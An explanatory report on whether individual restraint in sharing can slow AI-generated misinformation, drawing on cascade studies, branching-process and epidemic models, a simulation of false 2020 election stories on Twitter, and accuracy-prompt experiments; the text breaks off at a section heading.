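# Whether individual restraint can slow the spread of AI-generated misinformation

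## What can a person hold back, and how would that slow a false post?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who spreads it means to deceive. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) prefer this broad definition because motive is hard to prove. They add that the most troublesome items are often misleading without being wholly false. Their example is a technically accurate *Chicago Tribune* headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nobody had evidence that the vaccine caused the death, but the article became the most shared story on Facebook in early 2021.

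Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made misinformation much cheaper to produce. Content that it makes or substantially alters is called synthetic content, most of which has nothing to do with deception. Ordinary users can't control what other people generate, but they can control how they react to it. The usual advice is to scroll past a false post without sharing, liking or answering it. In this report, "restraint" means following that advice. Whether restraint slows a false post depends on how the post gets from one person to the next.

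### One video, three routes

In a hypothetical case, someone uses a video generator to make a forty-second clip in which the head of a town's water company appears to admit that the tap water has been unsafe since spring. An account with 300 followers posts it on a Monday morning. Within minutes, forty bots (accounts run wholly or partly by software) repost it.

One of the human followers, a teacher called Ana, sees the clip and reshares it to her own followers, and two of them do the same. The chain of reshares that starts from one post is a cascade, and the number of people or accounts to whom the platform shows the post is its reach. If Ana had not reshared the clip, it would not have reached those of her followers who had no other way of seeing it, or anyone further down the chain who depended on them. Some of her followers did have another way. In *Spreading dynamics of information on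 online social networks*, Meng, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how far friends' circles overlap on the Chinese app WeChat, and found that a user has on average about 24 percent of his or her contacts in common with any one friend. So roughly a quarter of the audience for a reshare could already have seen the post where the resharer saw it.

Many people will see the clip without a friend sharing it, because a ranking system, the software that selects and orders each user's posts, shows it to them. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) breaks down views in Facebook's main Feed in the United States, excluding advertisements. Between April and June 2026, 36.6 percent of these views went to recommended posts from sources the user had no connection to. Posts from friends accounted for 20.2 percent, posts in groups the user had joined for 14.6 percent, and posts from public accounts the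 user followed for 14.8 percent.

The social network X works similarly. It released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. X says the feed draws posts from followed accounts and a global pool, and a model then ranks them by predicted engagement. Engagement is any recorded reaction to a post, such as a share, like, reply, click or time spent watching. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action. A reply and a like can therefore count very differently. Li and Gao studied a version X published in 2023, in which the predicted actions included likes, reposts, replies, profile clicks, video views and negative feedback.

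Ana can therefore help the clip without sharing it. The model bases the predictions in the sum partly on past engagement, so her like, her angry reply and the forty seconds she spends watching can change what it predicts for her and perhaps for other users. If she scrolls past, the system has one fewer data point. Likes and reposts may matter more for false posts than for others. When Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of it for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4 percent for posts linking to high-credibility ones. The rest came largely from one-click reactions. They judged credibility by the linked website, though, so their comparison would not cover a synthetic clip with no link.

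By the afternoon somebody has saved the clip and sent it to a neighborhood group on WhatsApp. No engagement-ranked feed spreads it there, and it moves between groups only when a member forwards it. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them. Users can forward a message to at most five groups at once, or to only one if it already carries the label "forwarded many times." Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, collected 5.1 million messages that users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated from 5,953 groups with a median of 104 members. From this partial sample, they estimated that in a typical misinformation cascade each group passed the message to about 3.7 further groups, through nearly five layers.

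A full tree of that shape contains roughly 770 groups. Stopping one forward from the first group removes a branch of about 210 groups, provided that no other member sends the message on. Stopping a forward into the last layer removes only one group, and nearly three quarters of all the groups are in that layer. Most people who could hold back are therefore near the end of the chain, where it makes the least difference, and the forwarding label is their only sign of this. These figures are for falsehoods that had already gone viral, since the fact-checker labeled only messages that users had forwarded many times. Ordinary viral messages such as greetings and advertisements had nearly the same shape, with 3.5 further groups per group.

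### What studies count

Nobody can observe the whole process by which one person's decision not to share a false post keeps someone else from believing it. Studies measure parts of that process: the intention to share, actual shares, reach, or belief. A change in one of these may not change the next.

Intentions are the easiest to collect, because a survey can ask about them. Unfried and Priebe (2024), in *Who shares fake news on social media?*, showed 5,307 Facebook users in six African countries an article that falsely linked a vaccine to infertility. Of these, 52.1 percent said they were willing to share it on Facebook, but 13.8 percent clicked the share button when given the chance moments later. Part of that gap may be an artifact, since the researchers had put several tedious steps before the share to limit harm. Participants with weaker numeracy were more willing to share the article,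 but numeracy did not predict who clicked.

In *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found that headlines which more survey participants said they would share also drew more shares on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.44. A headline that scored 20 percentage points higher on willingness had about ten times as many shares. Researchers can therefore use surveys to tell popular headlines from unpopular ones, but the study does not show that a reminder which lowers stated willingness will also lower sharing, as Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge.

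Fewer shares need not mean proportionally less reach, because how far a post goes also depends on the platform's design. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulated several designs. Among messages that reached anyone, the median reach was 266 simulated users on a Facebook-like network, 663 on a Twitter-like one and 9,999 on a TikTok-like one. If recommendation supplies most of the audience, a large drop in shares can shrink the audience only slightly. Reach is also a loose measure of attention. For example, Meta counts a video as viewed whether or not the user watches it.

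The evidence conflicts on how much exposure to misinformation changes what people believe. Van der Linden and colleagues report that in laboratory studies misinformation changes beliefs a great deal, but has much smaller effects on attitudes and intentions. They also report that repetition makes claims seem truer, with the largest gains in the first few exposures. But field experiments that reduced exposure have not found a matching improvement. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election in which researchers removed all reshares from the feeds of randomly chosen, consenting Facebook users for three months. The amount of content from untrustworthy sources in those feeds fell by 30.6 percent, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from CSMaP at New York University.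 The participants' political attitudes did not detectably change, and they ended up knowing less about the news. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on belief in false claims.

One likely reason is that untrustworthy sources had supplied only 2.6 percent of the average feed, so removing three tenths of that changed less than one post in a hundred. A person who saw the water clip five times in a day might be affected quite differently, which would be hard to detect in averages over a general population.

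Van der Linden and colleagues note that people also share things they know to be false, because they find them entertaining or expect social rewards. In the African survey, 37 percent of those who clicked the share button had not rated the article as true. Convincing such people that the water clip is fake may not stop them from sharing it.

### One exposure or several

In a simple contagion, one exposure can be enough for a person to adopt something or pass it on, while in a complex contagion people first need reinforcement from several others. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) lists gossip, job advice and infectious disease as simple contagions, and treats behavior that carries substantial cost or risk as the typical complex contagion. Online posts can spread either way. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) cites earlier work in which political hashtags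 needed reinforcement from multiple sources, but more ordinary content often spread after one exposure.

People may repost the water clip after seeing it once, because reposting takes only a tap. Buying bottled water for a month is expensive, so a family might do that only after hearing the story from several neighbors.

The effect of one person's restraint depends on how others decide to share. Suppose three of a man's friends would share a false clip, and each share independently has a 5 percent chance of making him pass it on. If all three share it, his chance of passing it on is about 14 percent, and if one holds back, it drops to just under 10 percent. Now suppose he passes the clip on only after two friends have shared it. One friend holding back then makes no difference, because the other two still share it. If a second friend also holds back, he doesn't pass it on.

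Real data fall somewhere between these cases. Meng and colleagues followed 182 widely shared WeChat messages from 2019 and calculated the probability that a user would forward a message at each exposure. For 55 percent of the messages, that probability peaked at the second or third exposure. They fit the pattern with β(x) = αx(1 − γ)^(x^ω), where x is the number of exposures, α is the message's own appeal, γ is the 24 percent overlap between friends, and ω is a number fitted to each message. The factor αx rises because repeated sightings make a message seem important. The other factor falls because a message that several friends have sent has probably reached the rest of the circle, so there is less reason to forward it. On this account, withholding a share matters most when it would have been somebody's second or third sighting. The messages predate synthetic video, so the peak may differ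 there.

### One person and many

Nearly everybody who sees even a very successful post already declines to share it. The 182 WeChat messages had about 5.4 billion exposed users in total, counting each message separately, and about 24 million forwards, or one for every 226 people exposed. For 100 large messages on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, the figure was about one in 1,700. If Ana wasn't going to share a post, advice not to share it changes nothing, and she can withhold only her likes and watching time. If she was going to share it, holding back may remove a whole branch of the cascade or, more often, a handful of views.

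A campaign that persuades many people can do things that no single person can. It can remove the second and third sightings that a complex contagion needs to spread, and reduce engagement enough to change a ranking system's predictions. It can also lower the reproduction number, the average number of further shares that each share causes, and so end cascades that would otherwise have kept growing. But the campaign has to reach and persuade the small minority who would have shared the post, including those who share without believing, and it cannot persuade bots.

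A trial that shows a message to randomly chosen users and counts only their own shares can understate what a campaign would achieve if everyone received the message, because it misses the shares by followers that the message prevented. It can also overstate how much the campaign would reduce a clip's reach, if recommendations keep showing the clip to people whose friends have stopped sharing it.

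## How much would a cascade shrink in theory if some people stopped sharing?

Researchers often use a branching process to work out how a change in the reproduction number, R, affects a whole cascade. In this model, each share of a false post causes a random number of further shares, averaging R at every step of the chain.

### When each share causes less than one more

Suppose each post of a false claim, including each reshare, causes R reshares on average. The original post then causes R reshares, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total number of posts, counting the original, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R). A cascade with R = 0.5 has 2 posts on average, and one with R = 0.9 has 10.

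Now suppose that a random fraction c of the people who would have shared the post hold back. Each share then causes only R(1 − c) more, and the average total becomes 1/(1 − R(1 − c)). *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez, 2023) proves an equivalent formula for a population in which some people recognize a falsehood and quietly decline to pass it on.

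If 10 percent of people stop sharing, R = 0.5 becomes 0.45 and the total falls from 2 posts to 1.82, a cut of 9 percent. At R = 0.9, the new value is 0.81 and the total falls from 10 posts to 5.26, a cut of 47 percent. The second cut is about five times as large because each prevented share also prevents the reshares that would have followed it, and there are more of those at R = 0.9. These totals include the original post, which restraint can't prevent, so reshares alone fall by more, 18 percent and 53 percent respectively.

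Both values of R are close to real measurements. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed who had retweeted whom in two collections of tweets. In 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage, each retweet led to 0.46 more on average. In 39,547 cascades of web links from October 2010, the average was 0.90. Both averages stayed roughly constant along most of the chain, as a branching process requires. The 0.90 is probably too high for ordinary links, because the sampling favored links that had already spread widely. Neither collection consists of misinformation, but Gomez and colleagues found that false rumors in two other Twitter datasets also grew roughly exponentially at first.

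Most posts barely spread, so a typical false post has hardly any cascade to shrink. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced 622 million news stories, videos, images and petitions posted on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 posts. In the simple formula that means an R of about 0.23, so 10 percent restraint would shrink the average cascade by only 3 percent. About 99 percent of posts came either from the person who introduced the item or from a direct follower, and one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) found similar patterns in seven online domains, including games and communication platforms.

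The rare large cascades matter more, and they can occur even when R is below 1. Goel and colleagues simulated a billion cascades at a time on a network of 25 million users, with follower counts ranging from 10 to a million. The simulations came closest to the Twitter data when R was about 0.5. Large cascades still appeared at about the same rate as on Twitter, because a post occasionally reached an account with a very large following.

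Large cascades on Twitter were also shallow. Goel and colleagues measured the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade, which is about 2 if everybody reshares from the same account and rises as the chain gets longer. Among images and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median was below 3. In such a cascade, most of the reshares depend on one big account, and people several steps down the chain would prevent few reshares by not sharing. The data predate Twitter's ranking of its feed by predicted engagement, so a modern cascade may depend less on any single account's followers.

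### When each share causes more than one

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit and the formula no longer applies. A real cascade then grows until it starts to run out of people who haven't seen the post. Restraint can stop that growth only if it brings R(1 − c) below 1, which means c has to exceed 1 − 1/R. At R = 1.5, more than a third of would-be sharers must hold back. For the WhatsApp messages from Uttar Pradesh, which each group passed to about 3.7 others, about 73 percent of forwards would have to disappear.

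Restraint that falls short of the threshold still has an effect. A standard equation from epidemic theory gives the share of the population, z, that eventually sees the post:

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

If each person who sees a post passes it to R others on average, and a fraction z of people see it, the average person receives it Rz times. When those exposures fall at random, the chance of never receiving it is exp(−Rz), so z = 1 − exp(−Rz). At R = 1.5, about 58 percent of people see the post. If a tenth of would-be sharers hold back, R falls to 1.35 and the exposed share to 47 percent. With 20 percent holding back it is 31 percent, with 30 percent it is 9 percent, and at a third it reaches zero. Up to 30 percent, each additional tenth of sharers who hold back reduces exposure by more than the last.

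The WhatsApp messages show the same thing without the equation. If every group had passed a message to 10 percent fewer groups, and the chains had stayed the same length, a tree of roughly 770 groups would have shrunk to about 480.

### What one person's restraint is worth

When an average user who was about to share a false post decides not to, the cascade shrinks by 1/(1 − R) posts on average, which is 2 posts at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. But many shares lead to no others. If the number of further shares follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent and fairly rare events, this is true of 61 percent of shares at R = 0.5 and 41 percent at R = 0.9.

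At the WeChat rate of one forward for every 226 people exposed, though, a typical user who stopped sharing false posts would prevent, on average, one post for every 113 false posts they saw if R = 0.5, and one for every 23 if R = 0.9. Someone who shares often would prevent many more.

Above the threshold, when a person would share matters more than anything else about them. For Poisson contacts, a theorem in Gomez and colleagues' paper implies that the equation for z also gives the chance that a single share sets off a large cascade. At R = 1.5 that chance is 58 percent. When two people are about to reshare a new post, the chance of a large cascade is 83 percent if both do and 58 percent if only one does. Once ten people have reshared it, an eleventh makes no practical difference, because a large cascade is already almost certain.

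Gomez and colleagues also examined participants who decline to share a post and get the sharer to stop passing it to anyone else. If each sharer has two contacts and each contact has a 45 percent chance of passing the post on (R = 0.9), the average cascade shrinks from 10 posts to 2.9. The result depends on the intervention always succeeding.

### Random restraint and restraint by large accounts

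The calculations so far treat users as interchangeable, but some have far more followers than others. Epidemiologists have long studied which people to vaccinate first, and their work is relevant because a user who never shares false posts has the same effect on a cascade as a vaccinated person has on an outbreak.

If everyone has about the same number of contacts, R is simply the chance of passing the post to a contact, λ, times the average number of contacts, ⟨k⟩. This goes wrong if the numbers vary widely. Someone with 1,000 contacts is 100 times as likely to hear from a randomly chosen spreader as someone with 10, and then passes the post to 100 times as many people. To allow for both effects, one has to replace ⟨k⟩ with ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the average of the squares divided by the average. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, show that random immunization then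 ends an epidemic only if the immune fraction g reaches the value given by

1 − g = ⟨k⟩ / (λ⟨k²⟩)

Suppose that in a hypothetical network, 99 of every 100 users have 10 contacts each and the other has 1,000. The average is 19.9 contacts, but ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is about 507. If the chance of passing on a post is 1 percent per contact, R is about 5, and about 80 percent of randomly chosen users would have to hold back to stop the spread. If only the users with 1,000 contacts held back, the remaining users would have at most 10 contacts each, and R could not exceed 0.1.

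In scale-free networks, the fraction of nodes that must be immune approaches 100 percent as the network grows. The number of links per node follows a power law, so a few nodes have enormous numbers of links and ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing with the network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks of up to a million nodes. When nodes had similar numbers of links, immunizing about 38.5 percent ended the epidemic, whether they chose the nodes at random or picked the best-connected ones. In the scale-free network, random immunization failed at every level short of 100 percent, but immunizing the best-connected 16 percent ended the epidemic. On a real map of 6,313 points of the internet, immunizing a random quarter of the nodes cut the level of infection by less than half.

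Finding the best-connected people normally requires a map of the whole network. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham) describes a way to avoid this: choose people at random, ask each to name a random acquaintance, and immunize the acquaintance. People with many contacts are more likely to be named. In scale-free networks, this method lowers the critical fraction from nearly everyone to about 25 percent. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) gives a similar range of 20 to 25 percent and places the method between random and fully targeted immunization. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, following a random path from contact to contact and immunizing everyone along it works equally well. A campaign for restraint could ask each person it reaches to pass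 the advice to one friend, but this would help only if popular friends took the advice as readily as everyone else.

These results probably understate the effect of random restraint on a service like X, because following there goes in one direction. A user who follows many accounts sees more posts but has less attention for each. Gleeson and colleagues found that a model in which a user's chance of retweeting a given message is inversely proportional to the number of accounts they follow matched Twitter data better than one in which every user is equally likely to retweet it. In the better model, the two effects cancel out, so the people who retweet have the same mix of follower counts as users in general. R is then the chance of a retweet times the average number of followers, with no squared term, so if a random 10 percent of users stop sharing, R falls by 10 percent.

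Large accounts still matter more. If "contacts" in the made-up network are followers, the 1 percent of users with 1,000 followers together have half of the total audience. R would halve if they stopped sharing, but would fall by only 1 percent if the same number of randomly chosen users stopped.

### A simulation of false election stories on Twitter

The formulas so far leave out time, although most of a false story's spread on a platform may happen within hours. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) built a model that includes time and fitted it to real posts. They started with 1.04 billion tweets about the 2020 US election, in which analysts had identified 430 false or misleading stories. From these they extracted 544 bursts of rapid growth and decay. The model fitted 454 bursts, containing about 10.5 million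 posts, well enough to use.

It advances in steps of five minutes:

E[yₜ] = exp(α + βvₜ₋₁)

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ · δe^(−λt) + xₜ₋₁

xₜ₋₁ = log(ΣFⱼ)

The first line gives the expected number of posts about the story in interval t, counting tweets, retweets, quote tweets and replies. This number depends on a base rate α and on v, the story's visibility on Twitter at that moment, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call virality. β sets how strongly visibility increases posting. In the second line, old visibility fades at a rate that depends on δ and λ (a decay rate here, not the λ of the network formula), and new visibility x is added. The third line defines x as the logarithm of the combined follower counts, Fⱼ, of everyone who posted in the previous interval.

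Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated the parameters separately for each of the 454 bursts, then simulated every burst 500 times. Each run began with the real posts from the first five minutes. The model generated the later posts and drew the posters' follower counts from the actual accounts that had posted at that stage. With no intervention, the simulations produced about 10.8 million posts, compared with 10.4 million in the data.

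They modeled a nudge toward restraint by multiplying every follower count by (1 − η), where η is the cut in sharing. The table compares their results with the simple formula 1/(1 − R(1 − c)).

| Reduction in total posts if sharing falls by | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching process, R = 0.5 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Branching process, R = 0.78 | 15.1% | 26.2% | 41.5% | 58.6% |
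| Branching process, R = 0.9 | 31.0% | 47.4% | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 15.2% | 26.4% | 40.3% | 55.6% |

An R of 0.78 reproduces the bottom row to within three percentage points, though the two models have different equations and the match may be partly luck. The simulated bursts responded to restraint roughly as though each share had caused 0.78 more, which lies between Gleeson and colleagues' two measurements. This value also explains why the simulated effect is always larger than the nudge, and why it falls from three times the nudge at 5 percent to 1.4 times at 40 percent.

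The left-hand column is the realistic one, since *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* reports reductions of 2.6 percent on Facebook and 3.7 to 6.3 percent on Twitter among people who had recently shared misinformation. That column is also the least certain, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 89 percent interval for a 5 percent nudge runs from 3 to 24.3 percent.

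They simulated several measures that only a platform can take. Deleting every post about a story 30 minutes after it started to spread cut total posts by 93.8 percent, and doing so after four hours cut them by 55.6 percent. Those figures assume the platform catches every story. If it caught one in five, the 30-minute rule could remove only about 19 percent of posts on average. A circuit breaker, which slows a fast-spreading topic without deleting anything, cut posts by 45.3 percent when it lowered virality by 10 percent after four hours.

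Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated a "three strikes" rule, which removes an account after its third false story. Applying it only to verified accounts reduced engagement by 12.7 percent, with an interval of 2.3 to 23 percent. A rule based on follower counts had a pronounced effect only when it covered accounts with as few as 10,000 followers, which would mean removing a great many people. Well-connected accounts matter in this simulation too, but enough medium-sized accounts exist to keep a story spreading without the largest.

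One of the results for accounts contains an error. Twitter removed 1,504 of the accounts in the data in early 2021, and the article states that their absence would have reduced engagement by a median of 30 percent, with an 89 percent interval of 10.2 to 22.7 percent. A median can't lie outside its own interval. The article also compares the effect to that of a 10 percent nudge, which would fit 30 percent somewhat better than the interval but doesn't settle which number is wrong. It is safer to treat the effect as somewhere between 10 and 30 percent. Evidence from real removals is mixed. Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* reports a decrease after the 2021 bans, while *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) describes vaccine-skeptical accounts that became more viral despite Twitter's removals.

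The article's main conclusion concerns combinations. Its modest package has four parts:

- a nudge that cuts sharing by 10 percent;
- a circuit breaker on 5 percent of content, which lowers virality by 10 percent after two hours, with a fifth of that content deleted after four hours;
- a continued ban on the accounts that Twitter had already removed;
- the three-strikes rule for verified accounts and accounts with more than 100,000 followers.

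Together, these measures reduced total posts by 53.3 percent. A stricter package reduced them by 63.0 percent. It doubled the nudge, the reach of the circuit breaker and the cut in virality, halved the response times, and lowered the follower threshold to 50,000.

The circuit breaker can't explain much of the modest package's 53.3 percent reduction. It applies to 5 percent of content, chosen at random in the simulation, so on average it can't remove more than about 5 percent of posts. The nudge alone accounts for 26.4 percent. If the effects multiply, the account rules must remove about a third of what is left, but the article gives inconsistent figures for how much the existing bans contribute. The package's result is therefore better evidence about removing accounts than about circuit breakers.

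### What the simulated numbers depend on

Multiplying follower counts by 0.9 models restraint as if one follower in ten weren't there. This is a reasonable shortcut, because the number of reshares depends on the size of the audience times the chance that each member shares. But it applies the same restraint to every audience and every story, from the first minutes onward, and the restraint never wears off. In practice, the people who heed calls for restraint may be those who rarely share. They may also choose not to share a story but still reply to it or watch it, which a ranking system can count as engagement.

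The larger nudge effects in the table are also hard to believe. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider effects far above 20 percent unlikely without a breakthrough in information literacy or social psychology. Their range of 10 to 20 percent comes from evidence that prompts help people tell true from false, which may not reduce sharing by the same amount. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) applies reductions of 10, 20 and 40 percent directly to the rate of engagement with Facebook posts, and describes 40 percent as an optimistic upper bound. It also cites correlational evidence that nudges lose their effect over time.

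A platform that cuts virality v by 10 percent can reduce the number of posts by much more than 10 percent, because the expected number of posts grows exponentially with v. Ignoring the base rate α, an interval with 1,000 expected posts has βv = log 1,000. Cutting v by a tenth gives 1,000 to the power 0.9, or about 500 posts. An interval with 10,000 expected posts would drop to about 4,000. If α is negative, the reduction is larger.

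Because v is a sum of logarithms of audiences, the cut can also be expressed in followers. If the accounts that have just posted have a million followers between them, taking 10 percent off the logarithm is equivalent to reducing the audience to about 250,000. In the model, a "10 percent" circuit breaker therefore has the same effect as a nudge of about 75 percent.

Deletion after four hours removed 55.6 percent of posts, so that was the share still to come at that point. The circuit breaker removed 45.3 percent, about four fifths of the posts it could have affected. This is not evidence that a slight slowdown works almost as well as deletion, and a 10 percent circuit breaker is not the same size of intervention as a 10 percent nudge.

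Bak-Coleman and colleagues deliberately left the follower network out of their model, because Twitter's ranking system determines who sees what and outsiders can't observe it. The model therefore adds up followers as though no two accounts shared any. Real audiences overlap, so restraint should do less than the model predicts. The model also treats resharing as a simple contagion, so it underestimates the effect of widespread restraint on posts that depend on repeat sightings to spread, as many of the WeChat messages did.

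*Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026) found that, in simulations on artificial networks, the effect of amplifying a false story depended on the network's shape. Amplification increased spread most where separate communities would otherwise have contained the story, and least where a few highly connected accounts already dominated. Warning users in advance had only a small effect, lowering the peak share of "infected" users, averaged over the networks, from 76.4 to 72.0 percent under low amplification and from 89.5 to 86.4 percent under high amplification.

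Bak-Coleman and colleagues kept only bursts in which earlier posts predicted later ones well. They expected the model to fail for stories with heavy news coverage, and dropped the long-running claims about Dominion voting machines. Restraint can reduce sharing most in the kind of burst that remained, so the results probably overstate its effect on stories that television and news sites also carry. Even for the stories they kept, only 40 percent of posts fell within the largest burst. They estimated the effect on later discussion with a regression, assuming that an intervention doesn't change the relation between a burst's size and the discussion that follows. But they also capped the simulated posts in each interval at twice the number observed, to keep rare runs from growing extremely large, and this makes interventions look slightly weaker.

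The model's 10.8 million simulated posts come close to the 10.4 million real ones, which shows that it can reproduce the data it was fitted to, but not what would happen if people changed their behavior. Testing that would have required Twitter to introduce the measures in some places and not others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues considered such a trial impractical and ethically doubtful before other scientists had examined the idea. They compare their position to that of climate modelers, who have no second Earth to experiment on. The comparison is not quite exact, because a platform can run randomized trials on its users.

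A newer model produced a much smaller benefit from persuasion. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models seeing a post and reacting to it as two stages. It takes the strongest effect from a YouTube field experiment, in which short videos taught viewers to recognize manipulation techniques, and applies it to Twitter data. That effect was a Cohen's h of 0.13, equivalent to moving a proportion from 50 percent to about 43.5 percent. The simulated changes were about as modest, even though the model assumes that the lesson carries over from YouTube to Twitter, lasts a full month and reduces sharing in proportion to susceptibility. The model also assumes that each user sees the same total number of posts, so when one person holds back a false post, another post takes its place in a follower's feed, and it could as easily be false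 as true.

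## Do reminders about accuracy reduce the sharing of falsehoods on real platforms?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed in their model that nudges cut sharing by 5 to 40 percent. The nudge researchers have tested most is the accuracy prompt, a short message that reminds users to consider whether content is true. A prompt doesn't single out any post as false, so a platform can use it before anyone has checked a claim. It could also work in an encrypted app such as WhatsApp.

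### Why a reminder might change what people share

People often share headlines that they wouldn't call true. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines from social media, half of them false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group would consider sharing true headlines only 5.9 points more often than false ones, but headlines that suited their own party 19.3 points more often than those that didn't. One false story claimed that police had arrested 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7 percent of Republicans thought it accurate, but 51.1 percent would have considered sharing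 it.

Three explanations would fit these results. People may be confused about what is true, they may care more about their party than about truth, or they may care about truth but not think of it when they share. Pennycook and colleagues argue mainly for the third, the inattention account. When they asked participants how much it mattered to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important." But a social media feed draws attention to other things, such as what friends will like or which side a post helps. On this account, several values could affect a decision to share, but only the ones a person is thinking about at that moment do.

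Reminders can help test whether people share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about accuracy. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out that someone who knowingly shares falsehoods, such as a troll, learns nothing from a reminder. But a reminder should make someone who hadn't thought about accuracy less willing to share, especially when the headline looks false on reflection. In three of Pennycook and colleagues' survey experiments, prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that people had rated least accurate beforehand.

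Pennycook and colleagues also tried to measure how much inattention contributes to the sharing of falsehoods, compared with mistaken belief and a willingness to share headlines known to be false. In an experiment with 710 Americans, one group had to rate the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. This group was willing to share 51.2 percent fewer false headlines than an untreated group, and the researchers attribute the difference to inattention. Of the false headlines the untreated group was willing to share, they attribute another 33.1 percent to mistaken belief and 15.8 percent to a willingness to share headlines despite rating them inaccurate. The 51.2 percent figure may be too high, because people who have just marked a headline as false may not like to admit that they would share it anyway.

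### What survey participants say they would share

Most prompts ask much less of people than rating every headline, and they achieve less. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled all 20 prompt experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, published or not, with 26,863 participants. In the most common prompt, people rated one unrelated headline before the task began. Others gave tips, played a short video, or told participants that most people value accuracy.

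Accuracy prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10 percent, from 0.341 to 0.309 on a scale from 0 to 1, and barely changed intentions to share true ones. Pennycook and Rand also report a 71.7 percent rise in "sharing discernment," the difference between the two, but that figure is large mainly because the difference started at only 0.053. Rating a single headline reduced intentions to share false ones by 8.2 percent, and combining that with further prompts reduced them by 16.5 percent. Prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

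The result holds outside the United States. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* gave each of more than 34,000 participants ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. A prompt reduced sharing of the false ones by 9.4 percent, according to Lin and colleagues in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. A third large study, *Combating misinformation*, tested nine interventions side by side on 33,233 Americans, including accuracy nudges, literacy tips, debunking and inoculation, which teaches people how manipulation works. Many of the nine helped participants distinguish true headlines from false or misleading ones, both in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share. That is good news for anyone who wants to intervene, but because methods with quite different mechanisms also work, the success of prompts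 is weaker evidence that inattention was the problem.

All of these participants knew they were in a study, and many saw as many false headlines as true ones, a far higher share of falsehoods than in most real feeds. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders to differentiate news* came somewhat closer to a real feed by mixing news with ordinary social posts. Prompts still improved the quality of the news people shared, but they did not change what people liked. That leaves a real gap in restraint, because likes also count toward a post's ranking.

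### A private message to 5,379 Twitter users

Pennycook and colleagues also tested their idea on Twitter, with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. They sent each user a private message asking how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. The researchers chose the date of each message at random, so they could compare what people shared in the 24 hours after the message with what others, who were still waiting for theirs, shared in the same period.

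The outcome was the quality of the news sites that users linked to, as scored by professional fact-checkers. Infowars scores 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The users' average was 0.34 before the message, which raised it by 0.007, about a thirtieth of the distance between Breitbart and Fox News. This is a rise of 2.1 percent over all days, or 4.8 percent excluding days when a user wouldn't have tweeted anyway. Link quality improved in plain retweets, but not in posts that users wrote themselves or retweeted with a comment. The inattention account predicts this, since a plain retweet takes less thought.

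The effect was fairly robust, with a significant improvement in 82.3 percent of the 192 versions of the analysis that Pennycook and colleagues ran. But the experiment has less to do with outright falsehood than the paper's title suggests. Only 0.9 percent of the news links that these users shared before the message went to fake news sites, while 45.7 percent went to hyperpartisan ones, so the message mostly moved people from hyperpartisan sites toward mainstream ones. The participants had also followed the researchers' accounts back, which many users wouldn't do, and no comparison group got a message about something else.

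### Prompts as advertisements

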